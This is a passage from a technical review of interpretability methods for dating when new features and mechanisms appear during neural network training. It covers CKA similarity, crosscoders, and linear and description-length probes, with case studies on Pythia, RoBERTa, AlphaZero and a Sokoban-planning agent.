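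A large drop in similarity sometimes accompanies a real improvement, but it remains unclear what is new. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. In deep layers, CKA similarity with the original pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. This drop alone does not show whether fine-tuning created the information needed to answer the questions.

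To check how much of the relevant information was already in the pretrained layers, the researchers froze them and trained only the token embeddings and a linear readout. In the largest model, this gave an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 44.7%, compared with 26.1% when the frozen layers were random and 65.8% after full fine-tuning. Nearly half of full fine-tuning's improvement over the random network was therefore available without changing the pretrained layers. CKA had shown that fine-tuning reorganised the representations, but not how much of this information was there beforehand.

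### Baselines for the score

A similarity score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated representations would score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for pairs of trained models. The score was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). These comparisons are between separate models, not checkpoints of one model, but they show that similarity can come from the architecture and the inputs, without any shared learning.

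Too few inputs can inflate the score as well. If two representations consist of independent random noise, with $p$ units and $n$ inputs, the ordinary formula gives a CKA of roughly

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 4,096 units and 200 inputs, that is 0.95, even though the representations have nothing in common. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias is usually smaller. In *PRISM*, for example, the same procedure gave 0.9993 after RL but 0.41 for mid-training, so the small number of inputs can't by itself explain the high scores. Runwal and colleagues also resampled their texts and found that the scores after RL varied by at most 0.0001. This shows that the score is stable across samples of similar text, but not that it would detect a small mechanism.

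Comparing several random seeds helps to show which differences are ordinary variation between training runs. Park found that CKA varied considerably even between models trained on the same task with different seeds. Sharon and Dar used a random network as a baseline for the first layer of ResNet-18. Late in training with Adam, this layer was more similar to its initial state than it had been when the network performed best on test images. But it was almost as similar to an unrelated random network, so this is little evidence that the layer had returned to its own starting weights.

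For checkpoints, a more direct baseline is to resume training twice from the earlier checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. If the layer only drifts at random, the two copies should end up further from each other than either is from the starting point. If both copies learn the same new feature, they should be closer to each other than to the starting point. This control can separate random drift from systematic change, but it can't show that a feature is new, because both copies might have strengthened the same old one.

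### Other scores and tests of function

Some of the false alarms depend on the choice of score. Neighbour overlap measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same at both checkpoints. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching distances can change CKA even if their order stays the same. Such stretching doesn't change neighbour overlap. The single distant input in the earlier example would also affect neighbour overlap much less, since it can change only its own neighbours and those of the few inputs that have it as a neighbour.

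*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* proposes a score that stays stable when the representation changes but the classes remain linearly separable. This is sensible for comparing finished classifiers, but the score can miss new mechanisms, because a feature may form before it affects how easily the classes can be separated. A score that is insensitive to more kinds of change gives fewer false alarms but can miss more new features.

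Sharon and Dar tried a score based on the classification task. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier on the layer's representations, then measured how often the classifiers from two checkpoints agreed on 2,500 points in each of 500 planes through the space of images. In the first layer of ResNet-18, this agreement varied over a wider range than CKA, which stayed high throughout. So the features relevant to the task had changed more than CKA indicated. Training the classifiers introduces some randomness, and the method takes so much computation that they used it in only some of their experiments.

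Sensible mathematical properties don't make a similarity score reliable, so Ding and colleagues tested these scores against known differences in what networks do. In one kind of test, they deleted principal components from a representation and checked whether the score fell along with accuracy. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that CKA similarity stayed high even after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. Procrustes distance tracked functional changes better overall. The survey also describes a study in which CKA and Procrustes both did better than scores based on CCA, so the evidence against CKA is stronger for some comparisons than for others.

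Researchers could run the same kind of test on a drop in similarity between checkpoints. They could find the directions in the later representation that the earlier one can't reconstruct, delete them, and measure the loss on the inputs where those directions are most active. If the loss rises much more than it does when they delete other directions of equal variance, the network is using something that the earlier checkpoint lacked, at least in linearly readable form. A direction may still mix several features, which is one reason to train a crosscoder on the two checkpoints instead.

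## Can a feature dictionary shared by checkpoints show which features are new?

A similarity score can't show what changed, because different changes can produce the same score. In the earlier example with 100 equally strong features, CKA fell to 0.77 when one old feature grew. It would fall just as far if nearly 70 new features of ordinary strength appeared. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a list of the features at each checkpoint.

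A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features for one checkpoint. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the text that activates a direction most strongly to work out what the direction represents. Training a separate autoencoder on every checkpoint makes the lists hard to compare. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features, so a feature might look new only because the earlier checkpoint's autoencoder did not learn it.

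### One code, several decoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to compare layers and models. Let $a_c$ be a layer's activation vector at checkpoint $c$ for some token. The crosscoder reads the vectors from all checkpoints and computes a single list of feature activations $f$, then uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each vector:

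$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c a_c+b\Big),\qquad \hat a_c=\sum_i f_i\,d_{c,i}+b_c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder vector $d_{c,i}$ gives the direction and size of feature $i$'s contribution at checkpoint $c$. Training minimises

$$\sum_c\lVert a_c-\hat a_c\rVert^2+\mu\sum_c\sum_i f_i\lVert d_{c,i}\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every contribution, so that only a few features are active on each token. If a feature is useless at one checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero.

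Since the checkpoints share the code $f$, a feature counts as the same at two checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, whatever its direction. Rotating the residual stream therefore creates no new features. The usual measure of whether a feature is new is its relative decoder norm, the length of its later decoder vector divided by the sum of both lengths:

| Feature | Earlier decoder vector | Later decoder vector | Relative decoder norm | Usual interpretation |
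|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.57, 0.76) | 0.95 | Absent before, present after |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | Present at both, in a new direction |
| C | (0.18, 0.24) | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.75 | Present at both, but stronger after |
| D | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | Present before, faded after |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features' relative norms formed three clear clusters: features shared by both models, features specific to the base model, and features specific to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model had between four and five thousand specific features, but most of these were not immediately interpretable. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to be active on many inputs and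 to mix several meanings.

### Grammar in three language models

*Crosscoding Through Time* applies the method to pretraining. The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of two or three checkpoints at a time, using versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. The main Pythia comparison used checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Pythia's accuracy at subject–verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

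The relative decoder norm covers every feature in the dictionary, most of which have little to do with agreement. So the researchers also measured each feature's indirect effect on the task. After "The granddaughters of every customer", for example, the model should prefer "don" (the start of "don't") to "doesn". The indirect effect is how much the log-probability of the wrong token rises relative to that of the right one when the feature's activation is set to zero. They estimated it from gradients, then divided its absolute value at each checkpoint by the total over the checkpoints:

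$$\text{Relative indirect effect}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

| Pythia feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
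| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word pieces tended to fade, while features for grammatical classes appeared or became more important, some after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, features active across several languages replaced many single-language features. The labellers didn't see these scores, so the scores can't have influenced the labels.

But these numbers measure a feature's importance for one task, not whether the feature exists. The preposition feature might have been present at 4 billion tokens without affecting agreement. The numbers are also based on absolute values, so a feature that hurt performance at one checkpoint and helped equally at another would score 0.5 at both.

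To check the scores, the researchers removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. The damage ratio had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the relative indirect effect, and of 0.79 (Pythia) and 0.84 (OLMo) with the relative decoder norm. The first result mainly confirms that the gradient estimates are accurate, since the relative indirect effect is itself an estimate of the damage from removing a feature. Decoder norms can be a poor guide to what matters for a task. Their correlation with the damage ratio was only 0.32 for one kind of sentence between the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens.

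Reconstruction was worse when the checkpoints were far apart. The researchers replaced the layer's output with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how much the loss rose. With Pythia's checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, it rose by at most 0.07 nats. With those at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, it rose by 0.54 nats at the last one, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 42%. Distance isn't the only cause, because a poor reconstruction also raises the loss more in a better-trained model. Poor reconstruction is still a problem for detecting new mechanisms, because the dictionary won't include features in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

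### Features over 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained each crosscoder jointly on 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They used models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. The others began to form around step 1,000, either abruptly or gradually, and most of these lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Before step 1,000, the model was mainly learning the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Around that step, most features also rotated sharply to directions almost perpendicular to their earlier ones.

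The pattern recurred with two other seeds, a GPT-2 model, a different text collection and half as many checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders and tracked features by when they fire, also points to an early reorganisation. It reports that the rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training. In Pythia's run, 1% is 1,430 steps.

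Ge and colleagues also looked for features related to the induction circuit. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the structure of the circuit. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so most of the induction features appeared after roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models differ, but many of these features are probably later refinements of an ability the model already had, so the step at which an induction feature appears is a poor estimate of when the circuit formed.

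Ge and colleagues tested whether the features matter by removing them and measuring performance on grammatical and copying tasks. Removing a few tens of the most important features was enough to disrupt performance, while removing random features had much less effect. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed earlier in training than features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk".

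### Shared features that look new

The sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature doesn't overlap with any other and, whenever it is active, contributes 0.2 to the earlier checkpoint's activations and 1.0 to the later checkpoint's. If its true contribution to a checkpoint is $b$ and the crosscoder reconstructs it as $u$, the loss is $(b-u)^2+\mu u$, which is smallest at $u=b-\mu/2$, or at $u=0$ if $b-\mu/2$ is negative. With $\mu=0.4$, the reconstructed contributions are 0 and 0.8. The relative decoder norm is then 1, as if the feature were absent from the earlier checkpoint, although the true contributions would give 0.83.

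Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature in the later model and with other features in the earlier one. The penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for a shared feature as for two separate features with the same activations, one for each model. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found such pairs with identical directions.

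A test called latent scaling measures how well a supposedly new feature explains the earlier model's activations. It checks the reconstruction error for signs of shrinkage and the reconstruction for signs of decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as specific to the chat model failed the test, so the penalty had largely produced the clear separation into clusters.

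Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch. Most of the features it marked as chat-specific passed the test. The researchers also added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the outputs, while the other half closed only 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the features with the highest relative norms did no better than the rest.

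*Crosscoding Through Time* uses the standard penalty, so some of the features it reports as new may have existed earlier. The relative indirect effect can't correct for this, because if the penalty has shrunk a feature's decoder vector to zero at the earlier checkpoint, removing the feature has no effect there, and the feature seems to matter only later. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong activations but behaves almost like the standard one for weak activations, so it could still erase a weak early form of a feature.

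Ge and colleagues' crosscoders also count a feature as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times the length of its decoder vector exceeds a learned threshold, which starts at 0.1. At that starting threshold, a feature with an activation of 2 is inactive at a length of 0.04 and active at 0.06, so a feature whose decoder vector grows steadily can seem to appear suddenly. The lengths also depend on everything else in the layer, because the activations at every checkpoint are scaled to the same average size. In GPT-2, large position signals dominated the early activations and made the other features look weaker than they were.

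A large dictionary can also split one concept into several features, each present during a different part of training. Ge and colleagues found three such features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each starting and ending abruptly. As they increased the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the number of features for this concept grew, but each checkpoint after step 2,000 still used almost exactly one. At least two of the three features therefore did not represent a new concept when they appeared. They consider such splitting rare and found it mostly in features that are active often. Comparing the directions of old and new features, as they did, is a simple way to find these cases.

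### New features that the dictionary misses

BatchTopK reduces false alarms but can still miss weak features. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and strong shared features usually displace a rare or weak new one because it does little to improve the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Delta-Crosscoder* by reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and adding a loss term that trains those features to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have known quirks, such as a false belief or a secret word. Adding or subtracting the top features it found reliably changed the corresponding behaviour, while features from earlier crosscoders had weaker effects. But these models had changed in only a few ways, whereas two pretraining checkpoints may differ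 in thousands of features.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve part of the dictionary for each model and prevent those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their version recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. False positives are more serious when dating a mechanism. Researchers also choose the size of the reserved part in advance, so the number of features in it can't show how much the model has learned.

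### New features and new computations

Even a feature that passes all these tests may not come from a new mechanism. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The tests can also miss a new mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were almost unrelated or opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, a change that the relative decoder norm wouldn't detect.

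A dictionary also describes much in the activations that the network may not need to produce its output. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split activations into components at each checkpoint, then fed reconstructions from only some of them back into the model. In seven models, they needed substantially fewer components to preserve the output than to reconstruct the activations. A new feature could therefore improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's output.

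Researchers could adapt Minder and colleagues' experiment to checkpoints by adding the new features to the earlier checkpoint's activations and running the result through the later checkpoint's remaining layers. If the output moves towards the later checkpoint's own output, those layers use the new features. This wouldn't show how the earlier layers produce the features, because a crosscoder trained on one layer is given only that layer's activations. Researchers would also have to trace the features back to the attention heads and other components that produce them.

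## What does a rising probe score prove?

Probing starts with a property researchers can name, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, whereas a crosscoder produces a list of features that researchers must then interpret. Researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from the network's activations. If the probe's score rises across checkpoints, the property has become easier to read from those activations, but a probe alone can't show whether the network uses it.

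### A new probe for every checkpoint

The researcher labels a set of inputs, runs one checkpoint on them and records the activations of one layer. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe takes the activation vector $z$ and predicts the probability of "yes" as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the network alone. The researcher scores the probe on inputs left out of its training, then starts again with a new probe for the next layer and the next checkpoint. All the probes have the same design and the same training procedure, so their scores are comparable.

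Training one probe and applying it to every checkpoint would take less compute than training a new probe for each, but it would make a rotated representation look like a lost one. Suppose a layer represents plural nouns near (1, 0) and singular nouns near (−1, 0) at step 1,000, and near (0, 1) and (0, −1) at step 2,000. The probe from step 1,000 uses only the first number, which is close to zero for every noun at step 2,000, so its accuracy falls to 50%, even though a new probe trained at step 2,000 would be as accurate as the old one was at step 1,000.

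Reusing one probe across checkpoints can also produce a false alarm. A probe trained at step 2,000 would score 50% on the checkpoint from step 1,000, and the network would seem to have learned grammatical number in between, when its representation of number had only rotated. Representations often rotate early in training, as most of Pythia's features do around step 1,000. A fixed probe is mainly useful alongside probes trained anew at each checkpoint. If its score falls while theirs stay high, the representation has probably rotated.

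### Linguistic properties in ALBERT and RoBERTa

Early studies applied this procedure to ALBERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2019 that predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained an ALBERT model for a million steps and used linear probes for four properties. The two syntactic properties were parts of speech and the type of phrase that a group of words forms. The other two, which were closer to meaning, were whether two expressions refer to the same thing and semantic roles (who did what to whom).

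In the eighth layer, all four scores rose together. The syntactic scores rose quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The score for semantic roles peaked near step 150,000 and fell slightly over the rest of training.

ALBERT may still have held the information after this decline, but in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The scores for parts of speech also differed between layers. In the layers near the output, they started lowest, rose steeply and then declined. A curve from one layer therefore shows when that layer changed, and other layers may change at other times. Learning can also continue after a curve flattens. In Park's transformers, the map of cities settled well before accuracy did.

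*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covered more kinds of knowledge, using about 62 checkpoints of a RoBERTa trained for a million steps. Scores on the linguistic probes made 97% of their overall improvement within the first 20% of training. Scores on most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best value. The model largely failed to learn the reasoning tasks, and it did no better than guessing at comparing the sizes of two objects.

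But these tests measured different things. For most linguistic properties, Liu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a weighted mix of all the layers. For facts, common sense and reasoning, they trained no classifier and checked whether the model itself ranked the right answer first, for example "shampoo" as something to bathe a dog with. Facts may therefore have been readable from the activations well before the model could produce them.

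A second set of linguistic tests makes the reported order more believable, because these tests needed no classifier either. For example, they checked whether the model scored "These casseroles disgust Kayla" higher than the same sentence with "disgusts". The model improved on most of these tests at least as fast as it did on the trained probes.

The order in which models learn syntax and meaning is less settled. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) probed checkpoints of another RoBERTa in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*. Probe scores for parts of speech and sentence structure came close to their maximum after 30 to 60 passes through the training text, while scores for semantic roles and types of name kept improving. In ALBERT, scores for semantic roles had peaked early. The two studies used different models, training text and probes, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

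### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe also learns from examples, so a high score may reflect the probe's learning more than the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve everything about the input.

Nikoulina and colleagues reply that the probe's own contribution to its score matters less when researchers compare representations with each other. If all the probes have the same capacity, their contributions cancel out, and any difference between their scores must come from the representations. That is only partly right, because the representations can change in a way that has little to do with the property being probed. Suppose later checkpoints make it easier to identify the word at each position. A probe for parts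 of speech can then memorise a tag for each common word, and its score will rise even if the network represents nothing new about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of memorising with control tasks. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

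On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6% on the real tags), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The same could happen with two checkpoints, so researchers should retrain the control probes at every checkpoint too. If accuracy rises from 85% to 93% on the real tags and from 60% to 68% on the random ones, there is no evidence that grammar in particular became easier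 to read.

A control rules out only the shortcut it tests for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probes could have relied on position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

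Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. Its 74.5% accuracy on random tags made this method look like the least selective probe in the paper, although another test there suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Representations also contribute, because they identify the word. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the property is absent. As Barez and colleagues describe it, we can't tell what the probe relied on.

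### Untrained networks and description length

The checkpoint from step 0, if it was saved, provides another baseline because the network is still untrained. Its random weights already mix the inputs into many new combinations, some of which may help a probe. If the probe's score at step 0 matches its final score, training has added nothing that the probe can detect. Random mixing can't explain a rise above the step 0 score, though easier word identification still could.

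Probe accuracy is a coarse measure for these comparisons. Voita and Titov (2020) note in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that it isn't clearly higher for trained networks than for untrained ones, and they propose also measuring how much effort the probe needs to reach that accuracy.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at labels $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length in bits is

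$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}})$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels assigns to the correct labels in the next block. With 45 tags, an uncompressed tag takes about 5.5 bits. A tag takes 1 bit if the probe assigns it a probability of 50%, and 0.04 bits if the probability is 97%. The total number of bits is therefore small when the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, and large when it has to memorise.

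Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a powerful probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. At that layer, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the real tags took far fewer bits to encode. Similar words tend to have the same part of speech, so the probe could predict the tags of words it had rarely seen.

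Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but their code lengths differ by a fifth. Code length could therefore reveal changes between checkpoints after accuracy has levelled off. The choice of probe may matter less for broad trends. Nikoulina and colleagues cite a study of small RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text, in which ordinary probes and description-length probes showed the same overall pattern.

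### Readable information that the network doesn't use

A short code rules out a probe that mostly memorises, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and measure how the outputs change.

Nikoulina and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment of this kind by Elazar and others on BERT, the model that RoBERTa is based on. The researchers trained a linear classifier for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT still predicted hidden words. Parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and types of name were important for this, but phrase boundaries were not. The score of a probe for phrase boundaries could therefore have risen steeply during BERT's training without the probe detecting anything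 the model needed to predict words.

The amount of damage is also hard to interpret. Nikoulina and colleagues prove that, once a property carries enough of the text's information, removing it raises the loss at least roughly in proportion to its share of that information. If the text contains 5 bits of information per word and the labels contain 1, that share is 20%. A large rise in loss may therefore mean only that the property was informative, not that the network has a special mechanism for it. Deleting random directions would again be a useful comparison.

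A property may also become readable some time before the network can use it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) compares probes with tests of actual play in Hex for AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. One concept was the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them. The paper suggests that AlphaZero first learned "pre-conceptual" information about bridges, which became usable knowledge about 60% of the way through training. A probe might give useful early warning here, but its curve would look the same if the network never became able to use the information.

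### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied probes to the chess version of AlphaZero across one million training steps. AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs an estimate of the result and a probability for each move. A separate search program uses these outputs to look ahead. The researchers probed only the network, which has 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations per block.

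"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" took many of its labels from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten scores for things like king safety and threats. The paper added 116 concepts of its own, such as whether a piece is pinned. A penalty on large weights made each probe rely on a small share of the activations. Every checkpoint was tested on the same positions from human games, so changes in how AlphaZero played couldn't affect the labels.

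For numerical concepts, the score was $r^2$, the share of the variance that the probe explains. Scores for many concepts began to rise around step 32,000. By step 64,000, the $r^2$ for Stockfish's overall score was above 0.75 from the tenth block on, and it levelled off around step 128,000. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly during this period. A second training run gave very similar curves. The learning rate was cut to a tenth at step 100,000, which might explain part of the levelling off, but not the earlier rise.

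The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with higher accuracy in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search program.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used two controls. Probes trained on the raw board did worse for many concepts, which shows that the network had made these concepts easier for a probe to read. The network can't have added information, because the board already determines everything it computes. Probes trained to predict random numbers tested whether the method could fit arbitrary labels. Neither control shows that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves, and the researchers say they measured only a correlation.

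"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also warns that a probe might read something that merely accompanies the intended concept. For example, the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions where the prediction was far more favourable to White than the actual score. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for such captures, because Stockfish's search handles them. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own evaluation of the position.

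McGrath and colleagues considered interventions but saw two difficulties. Chess concepts are hard to change one at a time, since moving a queen out of danger may expose the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but could put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its outputs might make no sense.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

AlphaZero has a search program that looks ahead, so its network has less need to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban-playing agent that has no search program and no explicit model of its environment. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

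The agent's network has three layers and updates them three times before each move. Each update is called a tick. If the researchers make the agent stand still for the first five moves, it gets 15 extra ticks and solves more levels. That resembles planning, but a different mechanism could have the same effect.

Bush and colleagues proposed that the agent plans with two properties of each square:

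- **Approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and the probe reads only those, so it has 160 weights for the five possible answers. Most squares have the label "never", so the researchers averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the five answers. In the last layer this average was about 0.85 for approach direction and 0.87 for push direction. Probes that read only the visible contents of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25.

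That baseline is rather weak, since a square's contents contain little information about the rest of the board. When the probes could read a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline for approach direction rose to 0.46, but the last-layer probe still did much better, at 0.90. The researchers also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action a given number of moves ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights but did only slightly better than probes on the visible board, which makes it less likely that a probe could read almost anything from this network.

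So the activations predict what the agent will do. But an agent with fixed habits, such as always pushing a box towards the nearest target, would also be predictable without having to compare alternatives. The probes' scores improved over the 15 extra ticks, as we would expect if the agent was refining a plan. In some levels the decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, or changed when the first route was blocked. These examples suggest planning, but they show only what the probes can decode from the activations.

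### Changing the plan

Each answer has its own vector of 32 numbers in the probe, $w_k$. Bush and colleagues added this vector to the agent's activations $g$ at a chosen square:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind:

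| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which serve as a control, worked about 30% of the time on the agent's route, and their success varied widely from one random probe to another. Disturbing the network is therefore sometimes enough to change the route. The trained vectors worked far more reliably, although the difference is modest for boxes in the first layer.

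Even so, the vectors might act as simple steering commands. Adding "never" to a square might just repel the agent from it. The interventions worked less well without the "never" vectors, especially on the agent's own route.

A further experiment is harder to explain this way. It used 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. If the agent pushes the box straight onto the target, it blocks its own way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking time, but it solved the vast majority when given enough.

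Bush and colleagues then gave the agent no extra time and added a vector at the corridor's entrance representing the agent stepping in. The vector doesn't specify where the box should go. When they added it in the second layer, the agent usually avoided blocking the corridor and solved the level. If the vector were only a steering command, it could explain why the agent went to the entrance, but not why it moved the box out of the way first. I think this is the best single piece of evidence that the agent works out the consequences of a planned move.

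### Dating the plans

To find out when the plans appeared, Bush and colleagues trained new probes on 50 checkpoints from the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. Most of the rise in the probe scores came early. At each checkpoint, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve if it first stood still for five moves, which gave it time to think. This gain was strongly correlated with the probe scores, and the agent benefited reliably from the extra time only once the scores were fairly high.

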